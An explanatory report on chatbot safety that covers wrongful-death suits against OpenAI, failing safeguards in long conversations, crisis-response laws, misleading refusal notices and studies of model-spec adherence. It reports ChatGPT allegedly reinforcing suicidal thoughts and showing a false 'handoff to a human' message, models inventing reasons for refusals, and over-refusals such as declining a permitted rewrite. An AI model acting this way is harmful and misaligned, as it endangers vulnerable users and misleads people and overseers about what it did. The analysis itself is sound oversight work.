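OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the court, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors going back several years. If the count is right, ChatGPT did keep referring him to help, but it also kept responding to signs of danger in much the same way. Someone who has ignored a hotline number fifty times probably won't call it after the fifty-first, so at some point the system needs to do something else.

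### Where the case stands

The courts have yet to decide who is right. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed in February to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI so that one court could handle them. The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

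State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June. In October, eight state attorneys general filed suits accusing the company of overstating how safe its products are (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). As of 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

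Part of the answer may depend on whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that product liability law traditionally doesn't cover services, and that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". A similar case against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI might have provided guidance, but it settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. But the Raines request automatic endings under California's unfair competition law, so that request could survive even if their product liability claims failed.

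### Why long conversations are riskier

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in the month the Raines sued, acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, which bears directly on the Raines' argument. The model may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that breaks its rules.

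A long conversation would be riskier even if the model never got worse, simply because it contains more replies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each reply to a person in crisis is acceptable 99% of the time and that failures are independent. Over ten replies, the chance of at least one bad one is about 10%. Over 100 replies, it is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Models get worse at finding and connecting the important parts of a text as it gets longer. In Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*, Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American research and advocacy group, says research clearly shows that safety mechanisms work less well as a conversation goes on. Her colleague Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe adds that a model can drift away from its original instructions. Some products also replace older messages with a summary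 to save space. If the summary leaves out that the user mentioned suicide at the start, the model may treat a later question as harmless.

The independent measurements that Straight Arrow describes support this only indirectly. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers found that models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when the actions came near the end of a long interaction. This result concerns noticing danger in general and doesn't show how a chatbot treats someone in distress.

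In a study from January 2026, chatbots talking to users with symptoms consistent with mental illness failed 88% of the time on average, after only about nine turns. The study counted definitive promises, such as "I'll always be here" or "you are definitely fine", as failures. Such promises can mislead a vulnerable person, but they are much less serious than instructions for self-harm, so the 88% isn't a rate of dangerous answers. A safeguard that starts only after several hours would miss failures that happen so early in a conversation.

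OpenAI reports much better results for its own models. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the number of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. The Decoder reports that the share of acceptable replies in suicide-related tests rose from 77% to 91%, so about one in eleven still fell short. It also reports that OpenAI claims over 95% reliability in longer, harder conversations. The 91% and 95% figures presumably come from different tests, since otherwise the model would be doing better in the harder conversations. OpenAI also chose the standard and ran the evaluation.

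### The case for closing the chat, and against it

The best argument for an automatic ending is that it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A closed thread can't produce another harmful reply, however much the safeguards have weakened. An automatic ending also interrupts a relationship that may be displacing the user's relationships with other people. The Raines allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the one confidant who understood Adam and drew him away from his family. Gentler replies in a conversation that never ended would not necessarily have changed that.

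Ending the chat could do harm. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts for the first time may take it as proof that nobody wants to hear about them. They may also avoid the subject next time, which would make the danger harder for the system to recognise. Crisis counsellors usually try to stay with a caller until there is some plan to keep the caller safe. The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect, because counsellors have training and can send help, but it suggests that ending a chat without explanation is a poor default.

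A user whose conversation is ended can open a new chat. The model's safeguards should be stronger there because the thread is short. But the new thread may lack any record of what the user said an hour earlier, so a question that would have been alarming in the old thread could look innocent. Ending conversations automatically could therefore make the user harder to protect, unless awareness of the earlier warning signs carries over. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was researching how to do this.

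False alarms would also be common, as they are for any filter for a rare danger. OpenAI has said its classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting their thresholds. A lower threshold catches more of these cases but also flags more people who are grieving, writing fiction or trying to help a friend. Losing the whole conversation could seriously harm these people, though losing a single reply would do them little harm.

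Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of how people fare when a chatbot ends a crisis conversation and when it continues one. Randomly assigning suicidal people to be cut off would be unethical. Developers could learn something from their own records, such as whether users return, start another chat or follow a link to a crisis line. Until they publish this, both sides of the debate are relying mostly on analogy and a few terrible cases.

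I think there is a strong argument for a firm rule against giving information about methods of self-harm, but only a weak one for a firm rule that ends the conversation. A model can refuse every request for that information and still keep the conversation open so the user can reach help. This is less secure than ending the conversation, because the model may fail to refuse, so there should be a second safeguard, such as a classifier that checks each reply.

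### Steps between carrying on and closing

Developers have several other options, and OpenAI already uses or has announced many of them.

| Step | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to a crisis line | ChatGPT suggests 988 in the US and Samaritans in the UK | The user has to make the call |
| Break reminder | ChatGPT shows one in very long sessions | It is easy to dismiss |
| Change of subject | The Raines allege that OpenAI told ChatGPT not to do this | It can feel like a brush-off |
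| Blocked reply | ChatGPT blocks more for minors and people who aren't logged in | The classifier may miss the danger |
| More cautious model | OpenAI announced this for sensitive ChatGPT conversations | The tone may change abruptly |
| Message to a parent | ChatGPT sends safety notifications through parental controls | A parent has to set up the controls |
| Message to a trusted contact | OpenAI announced this for adults in February 2026 | The user has to choose someone in advance |
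| Human responder | OpenAI has considered a network of therapists | It is expensive at this scale |
| No open-ended chat | Character.AI's service for under-18s | It affects every minor, in danger or not |

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says the company would route sensitive conversations to its more cautious reasoning models. A second method keeps the same model but gives it a short summary of earlier warning signs, because some dangers are visible only across many messages. OpenAI reports that the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, and by 52% in cases of harm to others. They did not meaningfully change which replies users preferred in everyday chats.

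In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false note about a user's state of mind could affect later replies. The tests are OpenAI's own, and they measure the quality of what the model writes, not whether anyone was safer afterwards.

Alerting another person is the step most likely to help someone who ignores a hotline number, but also the most intrusive. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them. His mother said, "I was asleep in the same house, yet it didn't wake anyone up."

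OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) confirms that parents can receive safety notifications through the parental controls introduced in September 2025. But parents who think their child uses ChatGPT only for homework have little reason to set these up. The mandatory reports that the Raines demand would reach these parents too. They would also be a problem for teenagers who are afraid of their parents, and might lead others to stop confiding in the chatbot or in anything else that could report them. Sending the report to a school counsellor or another adult the teenager had chosen might reduce this danger.

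In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer adults' self-harm cases to the police, and gave privacy as the reason. It did send conversations about planned harm to others to human reviewers, who could involve the police if a threat was imminent. The distinction is reasonable for the police, since an unexpected visit from an officer can frighten a suicidal person, but it is less convincing as a reason to involve nobody. A trained responder could join the chat with the user's consent, though the product would have to be truthful about whether a person had joined.

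Luria recommends a more modest change, giving people "more natural ways out of the conversation". The chatbot would let people pause and give them openings to leave, instead of ending each reply with another offer of help, as it tends to now. This would have few drawbacks and would also suit users who aren't in crisis. It wouldn't be enough for someone in immediate danger, but it might prevent some conversations from growing so long.

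### What the law requires

The first American laws on companion chatbots require companies to respond to a crisis but don't require them to end the chat. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators of AI companions (systems that simulate a continuing human relationship) to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human.

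California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. An operator must have a protocol to prevent its companion chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish details of the protocol. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. A company could comply with both laws while its chatbot kept talking to a suicidal user for hours, so the Raines are asking for considerably more than either law requires.

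China considered a stricter approach in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. When a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, the draft would have required the company to have a person take over the conversation and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules took effect in their final form on 15 July 2026. Under the draft's approach, the user is neither left with an unreliable chatbot nor cut off, but the company needs enough trained people to answer at any hour.

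From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Outsiders will then be able to see how often chatbots encounter people in danger, which they can't currently measure, but not whether the referrals worked. ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine, who died by suicide, would add more than 100 referrals to OpenAI's total.

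## Does the message on the screen match what the system did?

A refusal notice can give the wrong reason for a block, and a chatbot can claim to have done something it didn't do. A product may also pass a conversation to another model without a clear notice, or behave differently from its developer's published rules. Deliberate concealment, poor design or a mistake by the model could cause any of these, and users can rarely tell which from the text on the screen.

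### Notices that give the wrong reason

DeepSeek has replaced good answers that its model had just written with notices suggesting that the chatbot couldn't answer. Its stock apology, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope", sounds like an admission that it lacks the knowledge. Another notice, about not being sure how to approach "this type of question yet", suggests that it might learn.

Stock wording isn't necessarily false. Copilot's "let's try a different topic" is evasive, but it makes no claim about what Copilot can do. OpenAI's "This content can't be shown" is accurate but doesn't tell the user why.

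"I can't help with that" is harder to classify, because "can't" may mean unable or not allowed, as when a pharmacist can't sell antibiotics without a prescription. OpenAI once asked its models for this kind of wording. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule from the Model Spec that a typical refusal should be a single sentence, with a short apology and "a brief statement of inability to comply with the request". The rule also discouraged models from commenting on themselves. GPT models followed it well, but Claude models did badly because their refusals were often long and included remarks that could sound judgmental.

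The rule was probably meant to stop models from lecturing people, and OpenAI published it, so it is hard to call it concealment. It was still poor design, because users couldn't tell whether a model was unable to help or was following a policy.

### What a model knows about its own refusals

People often ask the assistant why it stopped, but this seldom works when a filter was responsible. According to Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), OpenAI's moderation models run separately from the model that writes ChatGPT's replies, and the writing model has no information about what they might block.

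Suppose a filter deletes an answer, the app also drops it from the context, and the user asks, "Why did you delete that?" The context now contains the question but not the answer it refers to. The model's training strongly favours helpful replies, so it is likely to give a plausible-sounding reason, such as the sensitivity of the topic or a technical fault.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Creative Collaboration describes a user named Lemkin who asked Replit, an AI programming service, whether he could restore a deleted database. His worried phrasing probably led the model to explain why recovery might be impossible, without checking what the system could do. Someone who asks "Are you censoring me?" may similarly get an admission that is no more reliable than a denial.

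Models do better at predicting their own refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation with no record of the prediction.

| Model | Correct predictions, all requests | Correct predictions, requests it refused 20 to 40% of the time |
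|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% |

Llama did worst mainly because it predicted it would refuse far more often than it did. GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. Its accuracy fell to 56.8% when only full refusals counted, because it often declined part of a request and helped with the rest.

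These results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they look. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm. Two thirds of them were in the three mildest levels, and models almost never refused even the third. They refused 57% of requests at the fourth level. If they answered everything at the first two levels and refused everything at the fifth, an outsider who simply predicted "refuse" for the top two levels would be right

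$$\frac{20 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.57 + 5 \times 1}{30} \approx 93\%$$

of the time (the numbers 20, 5 and 5 are the requests per topic in each group). That is as good as Sonnet 4 and better than GPT-5.2. A model could therefore do well by judging how harmful a request sounds, without any access to whatever makes it refuse.

Predicting a refusal is also easier than explaining one. If the decision to refuse forms before the reason for it, as Son and colleagues suggested, even an honest explanation may be reconstructed afterwards. A model can predict its own refusals perfectly and have no information about a filter added after its training. To test explanations, a researcher could block some answers with a filter and others with a rule in the system prompt, ask the model why each was blocked, and count how often it named the right cause.

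Developers could easily prevent many cases where a model invents a reason for a missing answer. When a filter removes an answer, the app can add a short note to the model's context that records the removal and the general rule behind it. The model can then give an accurate explanation if the user asks.

### Telling a bad notice from a dishonest one

Repeating the request is a good first step in finding out where a wrong reason came from. Identical wording each time suggests that software produced the message. If the assistant cites the law on one attempt and its training data on the next, the model is probably making up reasons.

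Comparing related models can also reveal a separate filter. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology requests than Claude 4 Sonnet. They attributed most of the difference to the safety classifier that Anthropic had deployed with Opus. One of the blocked requests was for a study plan in synthetic biology. Someone using only Opus would have had no reason to suspect the classifier.

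Neither method shows whether a company intended to mislead users. A company that displays the same vague apology for a forbidden subject, an unsupported file and an overloaded server may simply have written one message for all three. It would be much more suspicious if the company had accurate messages for files and servers but said the assistant was unable to answer whenever the subject was politically awkward. Even then, the best evidence of intent would be internal, such as an instruction to staff not to mention the rule.

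### Actions that never happened

A message that falsely claims the system took an action can do more harm than one that gives a false reason, because a person may rely on it. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan, died by suicide on 25 July 2025 after a conversation with ChatGPT that his parents say lasted four hours. They sued OpenAI. According to a summary by the American law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they claim that ChatGPT showed a false "handoff to a human" safety message that did not connect him to anybody.

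This is an allegation, and no court has ruled on it. The case is part of the coordinated proceeding in California, according to *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups that represent the family. The parents are the first to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter.

*You're not rushing. You're just ready*, a CNN report by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, describes Shamblin typing to ChatGPT for hours, alone in his car. CNN reviewed part of the conversation, more than 70 pages of messages, and found that the chatbot repeatedly reinforced his suicidal thoughts and offered a crisis line only late in the exchange, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son's Suicide* (2025).

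The parents also say that ChatGPT had become much more like a person since Shamblin began using it. Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes a reply from November 2023 in which ChatGPT called itself "just a computer program" without feelings. By the end of 2024 it was greeting him with slang and a nickname. The complaint argues that OpenAI designed the product to build intimacy. When a chatbot already writes like a friend, it is harder to notice whether a person has joined. Shamblin had a degree in computer science, so technical knowledge may not be much protection, though nobody can know whether he believed the message.

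Unlike a crisis line number, which the user still has to call, a message that a human is taking over suggests that someone has already been contacted. If the allegation is true, showing that message was worse than showing none, because it could have led the user to wait for help that wasn't coming.

Such a message has three likely explanations. The model may have written it because its training text contains many similar sentences from support agents and crisis workers passing people on to colleagues. Software may have inserted a template for a service that didn't exist. A real handoff may also have existed and failed. OpenAI has said only that it was considering a network of therapists, so a working handoff is unlikely.

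OpenAI's logs could resolve most of this. A real handoff requires the model or the app to send a command to other software, just as Claude has to call a tool to close a thread. If the logs show a command and an error, the system failed. If they show no command, either the model made up the action or the message came from a template, which is more likely if other users received identical wording. Proving the message false would not show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, unless it had known from earlier conversations that ChatGPT made such claims and had let them continue.

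Software can guard against this kind of error without understanding the conversation very well. An app can reserve a distinct label, such as "A counsellor has joined", for messages that the other service has confirmed. It can also check the model's text for claims to have contacted or reported someone, and hold the reply back if the log has no matching action. This check would sometimes wrongly flag fiction, such as a story in which a character calls an ambulance. That seems a minor drawback, and the app could limit the check to conversations that already show signs of a crisis.

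### When another model answers

OpenAI said in 2025 that it would send sensitive ChatGPT conversations to its more cautious reasoning models. A user who chose a model for its warm tone might notice the replies become cooler just after they shared something painful. Without a notice that the model has switched, the user can't tell whether a different model is replying or the same one is reacting to what they said. Some people would presumably take the change personally.

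When a filter blocks one model and a second one answers, products differ in how much they disclose and how much choice they give. ChatGPT's retry button gives users the most control, since nothing changes until they click. The Claude app switches automatically, which is more convenient and still honest, because the app shows a notice and labels the answer. An app built on Claude's API shows whatever its developer decides to display. The API gives developers the information they need, but they can easily miss some of it. After a switch, Anthropic sends later messages straight to the second model, and those replies don't carry the marker that announces a switch, because no model declined anything on that turn. To tell which model answered, the developer has to check the model's name in each response.

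Suppose an app displays its notice only when it finds the marker. A classifier blocks the third message of a 20-message conversation, and the weaker model answers that message and the 17 after it. The user sees one notice and 17 unlabelled answers, and may well judge the stronger model by those answers. The developer missed the paragraph where Anthropic documents this behaviour, so the user is misled without anyone intending it.

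Anthropic also doesn't publish where each category of blocked request goes for each model. Developers who use the default setting learn which model answered only afterward. There is a reasonable case for not publishing this, because the recommendations change as Anthropic revises its safeguards. But nobody outside Anthropic can check in advance whether a blocked question will go to a slightly weaker model or a much weaker one.

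The clearest example of deliberate concealment is Claude Fable 5, whose limits Anthropic hid and only promised to make visible after people protested. Outsiders usually have much less evidence. To detect a secret switch between models, they could send the same questions every day and compare the style, speed and accuracy of the replies. A sudden change would suggest either a different model or an update to the old one, and outsiders would need a statement from the company, or its logs, to know which.

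### How researchers compare behaviour with published rules

A behaviour specification is a promise about how the whole model behaves, so researchers can test it without waiting for complaints. They turn each rule into prompts, collect the model's replies and use a judge model to check whether the replies follow the rule.

Ahmed and colleagues did this for 16 models from six developers, using 20 prompts for each rule, chosen to draw out both good and bad replies. For their main result, each developer's model judged itself against that developer's rules. They consider this a minimum standard because a model should at least meet its developer's rules in its own judgment.

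*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's evaluation, which uses 596 everyday prompts to cover every text-related section of the Model Spec. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) gave models four prompts per rule, ranging from a plain request to one that pressures the model to break the rule. *SpecEval* came out more than a year before *BMMS*, though Rhodes and Singer believe theirs is the first measurement of leading models against their own developers' specifications.

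| Test | Judge | Result on the developer's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | The developer's own model | Anthropic 82%, OpenAI 76%, Google 64% of replies followed the rules |
| Guo and Wolfe | GPT-5 Thinking | From 72% (GPT-4o) to 89% (GPT-5 Thinking) of replies followed the rules |
| Rhodes and Singer | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o broke firm rules on 36% of prompts, and two Claude models on 0% and 3% |

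Google's low score is the least informative because its rules come from Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to the company's models.

The last row exaggerates the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic because the two companies' models were tested against different documents. Every model in the study, including ones from Google and Meta, scored higher on Claude's constitution than on OpenAI's Model Spec, so the constitution appears to be the easier test. When Rhodes and Singer tested the Claude models on firm rules from the Model Spec, the models broke those rules on about 19% of prompts. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's firm rules about twice as often as two Claude models did, which is a fairer comparison.

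The version of GPT-4o tested was also old, released 16 months before the edition of the Model Spec used in the test. On a matched set of prompts, GPT-4o broke firm rules 41.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 31.7%, and the Claude models 22% and 23%. GPT-5.5 therefore closed about half of the gap between GPT-4o and the Claude models.

Rhodes and Singer's most striking figure is that GPT-4o violated 70.7% of the firm rules that applied to it. This counts every rule that it broke at least once in four attempts. If a model failed each prompt 36% of the time and its failures were independent, it would break

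$$1 - (1 - 0.36)^4 \approx 83\%$$

of the rules at least once. So 70.7% and 36% describe the same behaviour, and the smaller number is closer to what a user would experience, though the prompts were harder than ordinary ones.

This study provides little evidence about refusals in particular. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, and 87 of those came from the two companies' specifications. They also left out any reply in which the model declined to engage. They expect models to follow the missing rules unusually well, which would make the published scores too low.

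### How far to trust the judges

Rhodes and Singer had two other judge models score many of the same replies. A tested model's score changed by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the judge. In that sample, the original judge put GPT-4o's rate of broken firm rules at 35%, while the other two put it at 22.5% and 42.5%. The ranking of the tested models barely changed, so a buyer could use such a test to choose between two models, but shouldn't quote either model's score without its range.

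The original judge was a Claude model, which might have favoured related models. A check for this bias found only small effects, in no consistent direction. Guo and Wolfe's results raise the same question, because the highest-scoring model, GPT-5 Thinking, was also the judge. It beat GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, by two percentage points. The difference might be real, or GPT-5 Thinking might have rated its own style as unusually compliant. A second judge would help to determine which.

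In the study by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, three judge models assessed 5,000 replies against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of them, o3 to 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5%. On average, two judges agreed 72% of the time. That sounds respectable, but judges who objected at random at these rates would still agree about 52% of the time. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

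$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

Some disagreements were about refusals. In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined out of respect for the story. Gemini judged that the Model Spec allowed the refusal, because it lets the assistant push back against requests that run counter to the user's interests. Claude judged that the refusal broke the rules, because users may have their own text transformed. Two people reading the document could disagree in the same way.

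Judges can also apply a rule too literally. The Model Spec limited models to generic advice in emergencies, with a disclaimer about their lack of training. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges therefore marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, so a low score on "prevent imminent harm" partly reflected attempts to prevent it.

OpenAI tries to reduce such mistakes by giving the judge a short note on what compliance means for each prompt. At least one researcher reviews every note. The judge then scores each reply five times, and OpenAI uses the median. These steps should make the scores more consistent, but OpenAI also settles the hard questions of interpretation in the notes, before the test begins.

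### When the rules are the problem

When two rules conflict, a model can't follow both. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts by having models write requests that set two values against each other, such as following instructions and protecting a business. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models answered them, and a judge scored how strongly each reply favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Where the models' replies differed widely, the rules were perhaps unclear.

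The idea worked reasonably well. By majority vote of the three judges, all five OpenAI models broke the Model Spec in 9.7% of the scenarios where the replies differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. When one judge's objection was enough, the 9.7% rose to 49.4%, so the result again depends heavily on the judges.

Requests that could serve either research or harm repeatedly put rules in conflict, because refusing went against the rule to assume the best about the user and answering went against the safety rules. The Model Spec can also be too loose to separate good refusals from bad ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon, every OpenAI model refused. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives, yet the judges found all the replies equally compliant with the spec.

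This pattern helps identify the cause of a mismatch. If one model breaks a rule that the developer's other models follow, the fault is probably in that model. If all of them break it, however they behave, the rule may be impossible to follow, although shared training could produce the same result. Another possible cause is concealment, in which the developer trains its models towards something other than the published text. Outsiders could suspect this if every model broke a clear rule in the same way and this was convenient for the developer, but they would need to see the training instructions to confirm it.

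Anthropic faces a related difficulty because much of its constitution relies on judgment. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules offer more transparency in advance. *Constitutional Adherence* describes how Anthropic tests these vaguer standards. An investigator model studies 40 areas where the constitution's standards differ from what any well-behaved model would do, and builds scenarios around them, so that Claude doesn't get credit for ordinary good behavior. Each conversation is then scored from −3 (a clear violation) to +3. Still, a score of +2 for "overall spirit" is much harder for an outsider to check than whether a refusal was one sentence long.

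### What a better notice would say

A fuller notice would state who made the decision, which rule it was based on, what the system removed and how to appeal. For the chemistry student in the first section, it might read: "A safety filter stopped this answer under our rule on toxic chemicals. We removed the text from your screen and from this conversation, so the assistant can no longer see it. You can ask a more general question or request a review."

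The main objection is that this also informs people who are testing the filter. Some parts of the notice help them more than others.

| Part of the notice | What an honest user gains | What someone probing the filter gains |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Knows whether asking the assistant about it makes sense | Learns which safeguard acted |
| Which general rule | Can dispute the rule or its application | Little, if the rule is already public |
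| What the system removed | Understands why the assistant has "forgotten" it | Almost nothing |
| How to appeal | Can get a false alarm corrected | A free test result, if the review is quick and detailed |

Persistent people can already get most of the information in the first two rows. Fixed wording often reveals a filter, and Anthropic's API returns a category with most blocks, which anyone with an API account can see. Hiding these facts mainly keeps them from ordinary users who never planned to probe the system. Even for weapons, where a developer may have to be vaguer, the notice shouldn't say the assistant was unable to answer.

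Appeals need more care. A reviewer can reply days later with only a yes or no, which is enough for a student but not very useful to someone who wants to try hundreds of variations. The workload also looks manageable. Anthropic's most recent published filter refused about 0.05% of exchanges, which would be 5,000 blocks a day on a service with 10 million daily exchanges. If users appealed 5% of those blocks and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about 21 hours a day, or roughly three full-time staff. A product that blocks far more exchanges would need more reviewers, but it would also have more mistakes to find.

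Chan proposes company-level disclosure, in which developers would report how well their models follow each part of the specification, before and after release, and keep a public list of serious violations. A false handoff to a human would belong on that list. Chan accepts that some of this information could help attackers, for instance by revealing which signals a developer monitors, and suggests that public versions could leave out more than versions for clients such as governments. The same approach would work for blocks. The user could get the general rule, while an independent auditor could see the exact trigger and check that the notice was true.

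Companies might respond to this measurement by publishing vaguer rules, which are easier to satisfy, a risk Chan also raises. The same risk applies to notices, since "Something went wrong" can never be false. An auditor would therefore have to check whether a notice was informative as well as accurate. Many notices also come from companies that build on somebody else's model. Chan suggests that these companies might publish their own specifications, which would at least give the pupil with the homework helper somewhere to look up the rule.
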